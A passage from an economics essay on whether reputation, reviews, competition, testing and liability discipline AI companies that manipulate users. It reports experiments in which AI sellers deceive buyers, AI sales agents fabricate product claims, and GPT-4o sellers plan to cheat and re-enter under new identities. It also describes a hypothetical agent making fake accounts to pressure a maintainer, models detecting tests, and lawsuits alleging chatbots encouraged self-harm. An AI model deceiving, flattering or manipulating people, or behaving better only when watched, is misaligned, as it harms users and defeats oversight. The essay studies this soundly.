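Reputation alone brought in more buyers and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated as often as before. The improvement in efficiency wasn't statistically significant. Buyers earned 0.75 per round on average, less than half what they would have received by staying out. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognise a seller may have made buyers too trusting.

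Competition lowered the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35, and buyers usually picked the seller who charged the least for the thorough fix. It didn't make sellers more honest, but when combined with reputation and verifiability it cut undertreatment to 36%, the best result without liability. Even then, efficiency was only a little over half of what liability achieved alone.

Under liability, sellers still overcharged in three-quarters of the cases where they could, and buyers paid more than in the market without safeguards (7.77 on average). But overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, whereas undertreatment fails to solve a problem that was worth solving.

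Buyers did punish the cheating they could see. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57% of buyers traded in the round after a successful fix and only 32% after an unsuccessful one. So detecting cheating was a bigger problem than getting buyers to respond to it. Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, where buyers always discovered cheating and reputation had a much larger effect.

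Everyone in the experiment knew that the market would close after round 16, and a known closing date undermines reputation. But in another way reputation had an easier test than in real life, because buyers found out at once if their problem was unsolved. Someone given bad pension advice may not find out for thirty years.

Liability is also much easier to impose in a laboratory than in practice. Dulleck and colleagues note that a court may be unable to measure whether a treatment worked, and that the outcome can depend on what the customer did. Both problems arise when a business fails after following a chatbot's advice. Liability looks more practical for AI work with a clear test of success, such as a tax return or software. Requiring companies to show which model answered a question would be a form of verifiability and would prevent some overcharging, but the user still wouldn't know whether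 the question needed the expensive model.

### When AI does the buying

Software that shops on a user's behalf might be better than people at spotting bad incentives. Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub tested this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* by rerunning the competitive laboratory markets with GPT-5.1 as all four buyers and all four sellers. They ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each set of conditions and varied the goal they gave the sellers. The table compares undertreatment by GPT-5.1 and human sellers in markets without verifiability or liability.

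| Sellers | Undertreatment without reputation | Undertreatment with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The AI buyers stayed away at first when sellers had no goal or a selfish one. Prices then fell, and most buyers entered within a few rounds and kept returning to sellers who cheated them. They looked at the low prices and ignored what the gap between the two prices implied about the seller's incentives. Trade was also more concentrated than in the human markets, where sellers with any customers averaged one and a half, compared with about three in the AI markets.

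Reputation's effect on buyers' earnings seemed to depend on the sellers' goal. With sellers that had no stated goal, reputation raised the four buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds from 103 to 184. With selfish sellers, it lowered their earnings from 160 to 55, less than the roughly 102 they would have earned by staying out.

Chance may explain much of the reversal. The selfish sellers always used the cheap fix, so buyers with an even mix of problems would have had half of them solved. At the average price of about 4, those buyers would have earned roughly 1 per trade, with or without reputation. Combined earnings of 160 are possible only if about 70% of the buyers who traded had minor problems. The same calculation gives 1.16 per round for human buyers in the matching market, close to the actual 1.21. With an even mix, the AI buyers in all four of these conditions would have earned less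 than the 1.6 they could get by staying out. The earnings are therefore weak evidence about reputation, although the undertreatment rates don't have this weakness.

Verifiability didn't reliably help the AI buyers either. In Erlei and Meub's single-round markets, liability led every buyer to enter the market, whatever goal the sellers had.

The simulation shows that an AI model can understand a market's rules and still fail to protect itself, since GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly before it started trading. A shopping agent that looks for the lowest price could similarly reward sellers who cut quality where the agent can't check it. But GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may reason better about incentives. Each buyer also had only its own history to go on and couldn't read reviews, ask for a second opinion or test a seller with a problem whose answer it already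 knew.

Real shopping agents could have a big advantage over these buyers. A company whose agents act for millions of people could compare customers who bought an expensive repair with similar customers who didn't, and see whether the repair made any difference. A single customer can't make that comparison. But the company might not use the results to help its users, particularly if sellers pay it for recommendations.

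The instruction given to the sellers mattered far more than reputation did. Changing one sentence reduced undertreatment from 100% to a few per cent, but buyers normally can't read that sentence. In Erlei's 2025 experiments with human buyers, socially minded experts could outcompete selfish ones by delegating their decisions to an AI whose objective buyers could see. When the objective was hidden, buyers trusted AI experts less than human ones. Customers can judge a visible objective before they pay, but this helps only if the AI follows it and the seller can't secretly change it.

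## How one user's bad experience reaches other buyers

A user who catches a chatbot manipulating them can cancel, but one cancellation costs the company very little. The exit response λ in the deterrence condition becomes large only if other customers and potential customers hear what happened and believe it.

### Why people write too few reviews

Suppose someone spends ten minutes, which they value at $2, writing a review that saves each of 500 readers 10 cents on average by steering some of them away from a bad product. The review is worth $50 to other people and nothing to the writer, who has already bought the product. Economists call such a review a public good, because anyone can use it and nobody's use leaves less for others. Since readers don't pay writers, people write fewer reviews than buyers as a group would want.

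The legal scholar Arbel, in *Reputation Failure* (2019), uses this point to argue against replacing consumer law with online reviews. Unpaid reviewers need some other motive, such as gratitude, spite or a wish to look good. Reviews therefore build up slowly, overrepresent very good and very bad experiences, and sometimes misstate what happened. Arbel thinks dishonest sellers can thrive for a long time under these conditions.

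Amazon reviews cluster at the extremes, but people who rate products in a laboratory produce a very different pattern. Arbel also cites a comparison of online ratings with scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The average correlation was only 0.18, and about a third of the correlations were negative. Ordinary buyers may care about different things from professional testers, so this doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong. But 82% of American adults read reviews at least sometimes before buying something new, and many of them probably expect star ratings to be a better guide to quality than this.

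Few people write middling reviews, so reviews are especially likely to miss manipulation, which is mostly mild. Hardly anyone will review a companion app because it kept them chatting for another minute and a half.

### Private conversations and average ratings

One diner's bad meal is a reasonable warning to others because the same kitchen cooks for all of them. A chatbot talks to each user in private and adapts to what they tell it. Someone who asks it for recipes learns little from hearing that it flattered another user about a business plan. Buyers who read a complaint also can't check it unless the user publishes the conversation, and people are least willing to publish the conversations in which they were most vulnerable.

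An average rating can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a companion app treats 98% of its users well, and they give it 4.7 stars on average. The other 2% become harmfully dependent on it and give it one star. The app's overall rating is still 4.6. Someone who reads ten reviews at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one from a harmed user, and even then may not know whether they are at risk themselves. This estimate is optimistic, because harmed users may not recognise the harm or may be less likely than other users to write a review.

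### What a bad rating costs a seller

Ratings affect sales even though they are flawed. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found that when an eBay seller received a first negative rating, sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 43 a week after ten weeks, instead of 163.

Good ratings also let sellers charge more. In a controlled experiment by Paul Resnick and colleagues, buyers were willing to pay 7.6% more for vintage postcards from a seller with a solid reputation, according to the University of Michigan's *Reputation valuable for eBay sellers*. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a premium like this gives a seller something to lose by cheating.

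Later negative ratings had much less effect than the first one and arrived 25% faster. Perhaps sellers took less care once their record was no longer clean, or buyers complained more readily once somebody else had. If AI companies are similar, the first scandal about flattery would hurt a company the most, and another would do little further harm to a company already known for it.

Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a reputation they no longer needed, as theory predicts for a firm about to close. Others may have been running out of money or stock.

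### Buyers who leave without complaining

eBay's score for a seller is the percentage of ratings that are positive, so it leaves out buyers who gave no rating. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* explains why many unhappy buyers stay silent. Leaving a negative rating takes more effort than leaving none, and at least one seller has sued a buyer for doing so.

eBay's measure divides a seller's positive ratings by the total of their positive and negative ratings. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed dividing by all the seller's transactions instead. Suppose two sellers have 1,000 sales each, and one has 693 positive ratings and 7 negative ones, while the other has 396 and 4. eBay's measure gives both 99%, but Nosko and Tadelis's gives them 69% and 40%.

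Nosko and Tadelis were concerned about buyers who have a bad experience and then leave eBay without rating the seller. Every honest seller on the site loses that customer too. In the same way, someone who gives up on AI companions after a bad experience with one app is also lost to its better-behaved rivals. The company can see these departures in its cancellation figures, but other users can't. An app store that handles subscriptions could publish something like Nosko and Tadelis's measure. This would help against pressure to stay, which annoys people, but not against flattery, because flattered users stay and give good ratings.

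### Fake reviews

Companies can also pay for praise. Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, models a consumer who reads one review before deciding whether to buy. A real reviewer reports the product's quality truthfully, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a fake reviewer writes whatever is most likely to produce a sale. Naive consumers believe every review. Aware consumers know that some are fake but can't tell which, so if a review claims quality m, they expect

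P(fake | m) × average quality + (1 − P(fake | m)) × m

If average quality is 0.5 and a 0.9 review has a 40% chance of being fake, an aware consumer expects 0.74 and a naive one expects 0.9.

A fake reviewer who always gave the top rating would persuade naive consumers but make those aware of fake reviews suspicious. In equilibrium, fake reviews therefore spread over a range of good ratings and blend in with real ones. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 30% of reviewers are fake. Under Knapp's equations, fake ratings then range from 0.78 to 1 if half of consumers are naive, and from 0.65 to 1 if almost none are. The chance that a fake review produces a sale is 78% in the first case and 65% in the second.

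A campaign to warn consumers about fake reviews helps those who become aware of them, and also those who stay naive, because fake reviewers respond by exaggerating less. But it hurts consumers who already knew, because the milder fakes resemble more of the real reviews. If real reviewers want to help consumers as much as possible, they understate the quality of very good products to avoid looking fake, much as the honest mechanic avoided necessary engine replacements.

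In *Misinformation and Mistrust* (2024), Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li estimated how much fake reviews harm Amazon shoppers. They identified about 1,500 products whose sellers had bought fake reviews through private Facebook groups. Shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were bad at spotting which products used them. The net loss to consumers was about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price. It would have been larger if mistrust of ratings hadn't pushed sellers to compete harder on price.

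They also estimated that Amazon would lose a little revenue by removing fake reviews, so the platform best placed to clean up the ratings has little financial reason to do it.

### Penalising AI sellers for complaints

A platform could penalise sellers for complaints instead of leaving buyers to interpret them. Two experiments in 2026 tested this on AI sales agents. Yang and colleagues built a simulated market from real catalogues and told the agents to make only true claims in their product listings. When the agents had to compete for sales, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were still false, depending on the model.

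The team tried six wordings of the instruction, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would bring complaints and penalties made much difference, and it worked on just two of the four models. Those two still fabricated 43% and 48% of the claims they added. AI models acting as shoppers offered little protection, because they chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time.

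The platform in this market can't check claims, and satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. Its rule is to lower a seller's reputation each round by

c × (1 + s·r) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate that the platform tolerates, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c and s set how severe the penalty is. Mistaken complaints ran at about 5%, and the tolerance was about 7.5%. A seller with complaints from 6% of customers therefore loses nothing, while one with 10% pays for the 2.5 points above the limit. Penalties rise with reputation because buyers look less closely at trusted sellers, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. With s at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with no reputation.

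The penalty reduced fabrication only when it came with a note prompting sellers to reconsider what had hurt their score, and even then they went back to fabricating once their reputation recovered. Keeping the note in view for the rest of the run made the improvement last. This cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

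The platform decides how many complaints to tolerate by looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints and treating their rate as noise. This works only if honest sellers are common. Honest chatbots may not be, since all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann examined gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If a platform used the least-criticised chatbot as its standard of honesty, it might be choosing the one that flatters users most skilfully.

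The second experiment, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), added a financial stake. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor one passed off as good. Some markets had only ratings, while in others sellers could also attach a warranty backed by an $8 deposit, which a buyer could claim by paying $1 to prove that the description was false. At those prices, a seller who offers a warranty and expects buyers to challenge more than a quarter of false descriptions does better by selling the good product.

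In the average run with ratings alone, 46 of 357 sales were of misdescribed goods. With warranties, the figure was 14 of 462, and both buyers and sellers were better off. When asked about their plans, every seller in the ratings-only market intended to exploit the final rounds, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity.

These results come from five runs with an old model, and they change with the set-up. When sellers could exchange messages, misdescribed sales fell to between 7 and 10 per run even without warranties. Under a simulated price war, warranties reduced them only from 9.8 to 8. Warranties also work only if buyers discover the true quality after the purchase. An AI company could put up a deposit against undisclosed advertising, and an auditor or a whistleblower might claim it. But users who think their chatbot is objective won't challenge it for flattery.

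### What users were already saying on Reddit

People also discuss chatbots in places that don't ask for ratings. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from the three years to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into themes it found in the text. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

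The team then worked out how early someone watching the forum could have noticed the change. Its monitoring method compares the share of posts on a theme with its past share. It raises an alert when the share has grown by more than 5% and the growth is unlikely to be due to chance. The method keeps the probability of a false alert to 10%, however long the monitoring continues. For therapy posts, the earliest alert would have come on 29 October 2024.

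Dai and colleagues say the alert came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose August 2024 report on GPT-4o had already named emotional reliance as a possible concern. But the alert did come well before OpenAI took any public action, and before it published a trial on the subject in March 2025.

The researchers also chose to monitor therapy posts when they already knew what had happened. Monitoring posts that thanked ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and few people would have taken that as a warning. Software trained only on the forum's first few months of posts never raised an alert about therapy.

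The tone of the posts is a bigger problem for market discipline than their timing. A fifth of the posts about therapy (excluding those that also mentioned attachment) told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone reading the forum in late 2024 would have learned that ChatGPT was a patient listener and might have tried it. Some of those users surely benefited, but if others were becoming dependent, the forum was probably attracting more people to the product than it warned off.

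Word of mouth worked against the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Complaints spread across social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Everyone's chatbot had changed at once, so users could compare its new behavior with what they remembered and with each other's examples. Users can't make that comparison when they grow attached to a chatbot slowly, so word of mouth works much less well.

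### Publishing what users can't see

An outside tester can examine every product in the same way without waiting for a complaint. The best-known evidence that outside testing changes behaviour comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's letter grade from its latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

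The evidence that grade cards reduced hospital admissions has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions then fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The finding that diners responded to the grades still stands, but it is less clear that the grades made them safer. Inspectors may also have become more generous once a few points could decide whether a restaurant kept its A.

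Researchers have started to publish comparable tests for AI models. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend. Across 14 models, such behaviour appeared in an average of 48% of conversations, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps measured pressure to stay, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured how one-sided a model's arguments are. All of these tests use short, staged exchanges, so they can't measure dependence that develops over months, or what a chatbot does once it has a lot of information about a user.

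Testers can also catch conduct that no customer would see. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to get a change accepted into a software project, and the agent creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer isn't the AI company's customer, and the customer who set the task might see only that the change was accepted. A tester who records everything the agent does would also see the fake accounts. But models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

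It is unclear whether buyers use such test results. A hygiene grade is a single letter that diners see just before they decide whether to go in. Results for AI models appear mostly in research papers, use scales that differ between tests, and often concern versions the company has since replaced. The boycott of ChatGPT suggests that some users act on what they read about a company, but there is little evidence that people choose chatbots by their manipulation scores. A poor score for sycophancy might even attract some users. Business customers seem more likely to consider the results, because they compare suppliers before signing a contract and can pay someone to read the research.

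Even if few people looked for grades, they could still work if they appeared where people download an app or start a subscription. App stores could show grades there, but if the stores' incentives are like Amazon's, they may not unless somebody forces them to.

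## Vulnerable users and people who are not customers

A published grade protects the people who look at it. It might also protect everyone else, if losing careful customers forces a company to improve the product for all its users. But careful customers may have a good reason to stay with a manipulative company, because the money it makes from the users it exploits lowers the price careful customers pay.

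### When careful users don't leave

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) analyzes products with hidden extra costs. Printer makers advertise cheap printers and earn their money on ink, which costs ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. Only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. An AI company could similarly earn its money from extras that a companion persuades users to buy, or from advertisers whose products its chatbot recommends.

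Suppose a service costs 20 per user to supply. Of its users, 40% are naive, meaning that they don't foresee or recognise the manipulation when they choose a product, and the company extracts a hidden 30 from each of them. Competition pushes the headline price p down until average income just covers the cost:

p + 0.4 × 30 = 20, so p = 8

The other 60% are sophisticated. They expect the extraction and avoid it, which takes time and trouble worth 5. An honest rival has no hidden income, so it has to charge 20.

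| | Headline price | Naive user pays in all | Sophisticated user pays in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative company | 8 | 38 | 13 |
| Honest rival | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both groups choose the manipulative company over its honest rival, because naive users compare 8 with 20 and sophisticated users compare 13 with 20. The manipulative company makes 18 on each naive user and loses 12 on each sophisticated one. In the model, it can't turn sophisticated users away because it doesn't know who they are. A chatbot company might be able to identify them from their conversations, but if it then charged them more, they would have a reason to leave.

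The rival can't win customers by exposing the manipulation either. A naive user who learns about it can cut their bill from 38 to 13 by staying with the manipulative company and avoiding the extraction. That company loses 30 and the rival gains nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and because of it no company has an incentive to educate users, even if educating them is free. The Reddit users who caught ChatGPT flattering them behaved much like the sophisticated users here when they told it to be more critical instead of leaving.

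The honest rival does attract sophisticated users if avoiding the extraction costs more than 12. At a cost of 15, for example, they would pay 23 at the manipulative company. In the full model, companies then reveal the hidden charge and cut it to 15, the cost of avoiding it, and everyone pays 20 in total. So competition works better against manipulation when even careful people struggle to avoid it. Pleas to stay are among the easiest forms of manipulation to avoid, since a user can close the app without saying goodbye.

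More generally, the extraction continues as long as the share of naive users exceeds the avoidance cost divided by the amount extracted, which is one in six here. A public campaign that cut the naive share from 40% to 20% would therefore not end it. The headline price would rise to 14 and sophisticated users would pay 19, still less than the honest rival charges. The remaining naive users would pay 44 instead of 38.

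Naive users can also learn from experience. Suppose users stay for twelve months, and the extraction of 30 and the avoidance cost of 5 recur every month. Under Gabaix and Laibson's formula, the hidden extraction persists if naive users take more than five months to learn. In research they cite, bank customers paid fewer such fees the longer they had been with a bank. But new naive customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new ways to hide charges. Someone already in a crisis could also be harmed within those five months.

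### When deceiving users is profitable

In the example above, the company earns no unusual profit from manipulation, because competition forces it to pass the money on to customers through a lower headline price. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets where the price can't fall far enough for this to happen. For an app, the lowest practical price is usually zero, because a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never used the app.

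Suppose several companies offer free apps that cost 20 per user to supply, and each extracts 30 from every user later. All users are naive, and they can't avoid the extraction once signed up. Each company makes 10 per user, and no rival can undercut a price of zero. A company could still compete by exposing the extraction and selling an honest version.

Whether speaking out about the deception pays depends on how much the app is really worth. Suppose it is worth 24 to people who understand what they are buying. An honest seller can then charge up to 24 and make up to 4 per user, and it wins the whole market. A company with half the market makes 10 per customer by deceiving people, which averages 5 across all users in the market, so it keeps quiet. A company with a third of the market averages only 3.3, so it does better by speaking out. With three or more companies, at least one has a third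 of the market or less, so the deception ends.

If the app is worth only 15, no company can sell it honestly at a profit, and none gains by exposing the extraction, no matter how many compete. Competitors are therefore least likely to expose the products that users would reject if they understood them.

A better product on the same market can make this worse for naive users. Suppose an honest app worth 30 costs 22 to supply and sells for 22. Sophisticated users buy it. Naive users think the free app gives them a benefit of 24, against 8 from the honest one, so they stay with the free app. If a maker of the free app exposed the extraction, users would move to the honest app instead of buying that maker's product. A company with a third of the market, which would have spoken out without the honest app there, therefore stays quiet.

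Even the seller of an honest app may have no reason to warn users about manipulative rivals, because competition has reduced its profit per user to zero. Heidhues and colleagues find that it would speak out if it had a large enough cost advantage over other honest sellers. So a company that makes good money from an honest product is the most likely to tell the public about its rivals' manipulation.

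### When only some buyers have an assistant

AI assistants that spot hidden charges could make some naive users sophisticated. People without an assistant might then pay more, just as the naive users' bill rose from 38 to 44 in the arithmetic above. Huang and Xiao tested this in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), using a simulated car-rental market in which language models played the customers, the assistants and six sellers.

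The sellers charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees, one for returning the car without enough fuel and one for an add-on that the contract included unless the customer cancelled it online before a deadline. Half of the 200 customers received an assistant that could cancel the add-on once they approved.

When sellers' terms were held fixed, customers who had assistants saved $13.70 a day. Once the sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. More than two-fifths of that $8.70 came from the assistants making sure customers booked a car at all, because customers who didn't book one had to take taxis.

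Customers without assistants paid about $0.40 more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A simpler model of the same market had predicted $3.60. Sellers raised their daily rates but also cut their fees, which helped everyone who had been paying those fees. Across several versions of the market, unassisted customers tended to lose where sellers relied on high fees and gain where fees were low, though most of these differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

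The simulated customers read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite field research in which at most 1% of shoppers opened a licence agreement. But the simulated customers often failed to act on what they read. Without an assistant, they cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. With one, they did so on 97%, but that fell to 13% when a seller accepted cancellations only by phone. A manipulative company could easily copy that tactic, and a lonely person may have no assistant other than the companion app itself.

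### Where dishonest financial advisers go

The market for American financial advisers is the closest measured case of one where vulnerable customers tend to end up with repeat offenders. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the employment and disciplinary records of 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, a category limited to matters such as criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. The median settlement was $40,000.

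Employers did punish misconduct. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, compared with a normal turnover of 19% a year. But 44% of those who lost their jobs were working as advisers again within a year. They tended to join smaller firms that paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. These firms were also less likely to fire anyone for a new offence. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had more than one offence, compared with about 2% if misconduct were random.

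The share of advisers with a record of misconduct was 3.4 percentage points higher at firms that advised ordinary households than at firms that didn't. Misconduct was more common in counties with fewer college graduates and more people over 65. It was also more common in counties with higher incomes, perhaps because there was more money to take.

These advisers' disciplinary records are public, but Egan and colleagues suggest that some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Some firms can then specialise in misconduct, while others use their clean records to attract customers who check. The researchers call their evidence on this point inconclusive, and we can infer little from a county's average about the particular people an adviser cheated.

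Chatbot users could sort themselves in a similar way. If a careful company stops offering companions to teenagers, the teenagers who most want one may look for an app that doesn't check ages. The company's record improves even though those teenagers may be worse off.

### People who never bought the product

Some of the people a chatbot harms are not customers, so they cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them, and the neighbour has to deal with the consequences. In the experiments on flattery, the company gained goodwill from advice that probably left someone else without an apology.

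*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how investors reacted to these two kinds of harm, using 40 penalties that British authorities announced against listed companies or their subsidiaries between 2001 and 2011. The authorities kept investigations secret until they ended, so investors usually learned of the misconduct and the penalty at the same time. The table gives average changes as a share of the company's market value.

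| Who suffered | Cases | Share price over three days | Fine and compensation | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | No significant change | 0.19% | None |

Companies that harmed their customers or investors lost over seven times as much value through damage to their reputation as they had to pay out, while those that harmed outsiders lost only what they paid out. Investors apparently expected customers to forgive a company for harming other people.

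The 14 cases are a small sample, and half involved failures to report transactions to the regulator, which leave no obvious victim. A death after months of conversations with a chatbot is far more disturbing, and might well drive away customers who imagine it happening in their own family. But the result fits the deterrence condition, in which the exit response λ is close to zero if customers don't mind what happened. The same three economists conclude in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers.

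How much families can do depends on the user's age. A parent can close a young child's account and warn other parents, but the parents of an adult usually can't, and may not know that the account exists.

### Children and people in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Losing all of them would have been commercially negligible for OpenAI, because 0.15% of users is less than it could expect to lose over a mildly unpopular redesign.

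Teenagers are a larger group, but many of them pay nothing. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenage users spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could easily include a small number who talk to it for hours. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), a researcher at the watchdog group Common Sense Media doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are children.

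Most of the detailed claims about harm come from lawsuits. As of October 2026, no court had found that a chatbot caused the harm in any of the cases below.

| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mother of Sewell Setzer III against Character.AI, 2024 | Conversations with a chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide | Settled |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | Chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves | Undecided |
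| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide | Undecided |
| At least eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT harmed children, and OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing | Undecided |

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families. Because a settlement ends a case without a ruling on who was right, and the companies didn't publish the terms, other parents learned little from the settlements about how dangerous the product had been.

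Kentucky's complaint became more specific in October, when the state released passages it had withheld. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and encouraged another who was thinking about self-harm. The complaint also cites a user's email reporting a chatbot's abuse to the company's help centre. If these allegations are true, the company had received a direct warning, and the lawsuit over Setzer's death had not been enough to fix the problem. Oberoi tried the app and couldn't reproduce the behaviour, though a journalist's short test can't show what happens after months of conversation.

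The October suits against OpenAI concern much more than harm to children. The states say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it. Some of the alleged victims are outsiders, including companies that OpenAI's AI agents allegedly hacked. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is reviewing misaligned models. AsiaOne points out that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media tested that version and said some of its protections didn't work as intended.

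In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Why the products changed

Character.AI has stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. It announced the change in October 2025, a year after the Setzer suit, citing news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a week after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers followed in August 2026, two months after Florida sued.

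None of these changes seems to have followed a loss of users. Character.AI's decision lost the company users, because it barred some of its most enthusiastic ones from the main thing they came for. Its own explanation was about journalists and regulators, though a company might also do this to reassure adults who were thinking of leaving. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its over-flattering GPT-4o update after users complained.

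The timing doesn't show whether companies made these changes because of legal pressure or bad press, because a lawsuit over a teenager's death makes headlines the day it is filed. Companies may also have been working on some of the changes already. Their internal messages would be much better evidence, and the pending cases may make some of those public.

### What liability adds

Liability can supply a penalty where lost sales don't. Let L be what a company would have to pay in damages, fines and legal costs, and q the chance that manipulating for one period leads to that payment. The deterrence condition becomes

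g ≤ d·λ·δπ/(1−δ) + q·L

In the earlier case where users rarely noticed the manipulation, the company gained 5 and expected to lose 1.8 in future sales, so liability has to make up the other 3.2. If q is 2%, L has to be at least 160, or sixteen periods' normal profit. If only outsiders suffer and customers don't react at all, L has to be 250. Lawsuits are also slow, and if the company pays ten periods later and its discount factor is 0.9, that 250 rises to about 717.

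Payments on that scale are possible. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers from Facebook and Instagram. AI companies may also have fewer defences than social media companies did. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. By June 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 20 lawsuits.

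A lawsuit doesn't depend on customers noticing anything. Bereaved parents can sue even if they never used the product, and their lawyers can demand chat logs and internal emails that no reviewer would see. Liability also protected buyers more than reputation or competition did in the laboratory markets for expert services.

Legal liability works best for severe harms with a clear record. Nobody will sue over a guilt appeal that took up a minute and a half of their time. Even after a suicide, it is hard to prove what a chatbot contributed, because suicide usually has several causes. A start-up can't pay more than it has, so the prospect of a large liability may not deter one that is nearly out of money. Florida is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which would get around this limit if courts allowed it. Companies might also respond to the threat of lawsuits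 by making their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all, leaving some people with nobody to talk to.

A company that changes its product under legal pressure has a reason to want the same rules for its rivals. Soon after it settled, Meta urged competitors to adopt similar safety measures, and OpenAI has called for industry-wide policies. In the example at the start of this section, a company that gave up hidden extraction on its own would have to charge 20 while its rivals charged 8. If the law banned it for every company, all users would pay 20. Naive users would save 18 each, and sophisticated users would pay 7 more than they do now.

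## Leaving a product: switching costs, attachment and network effects

Unlike a legal ban on manipulation, market discipline protects people who stay with a product only if enough others leave. A user who notices and resents the manipulation may still decide that moving to a rival isn't worth the trouble.

### How much harm a user will put up with

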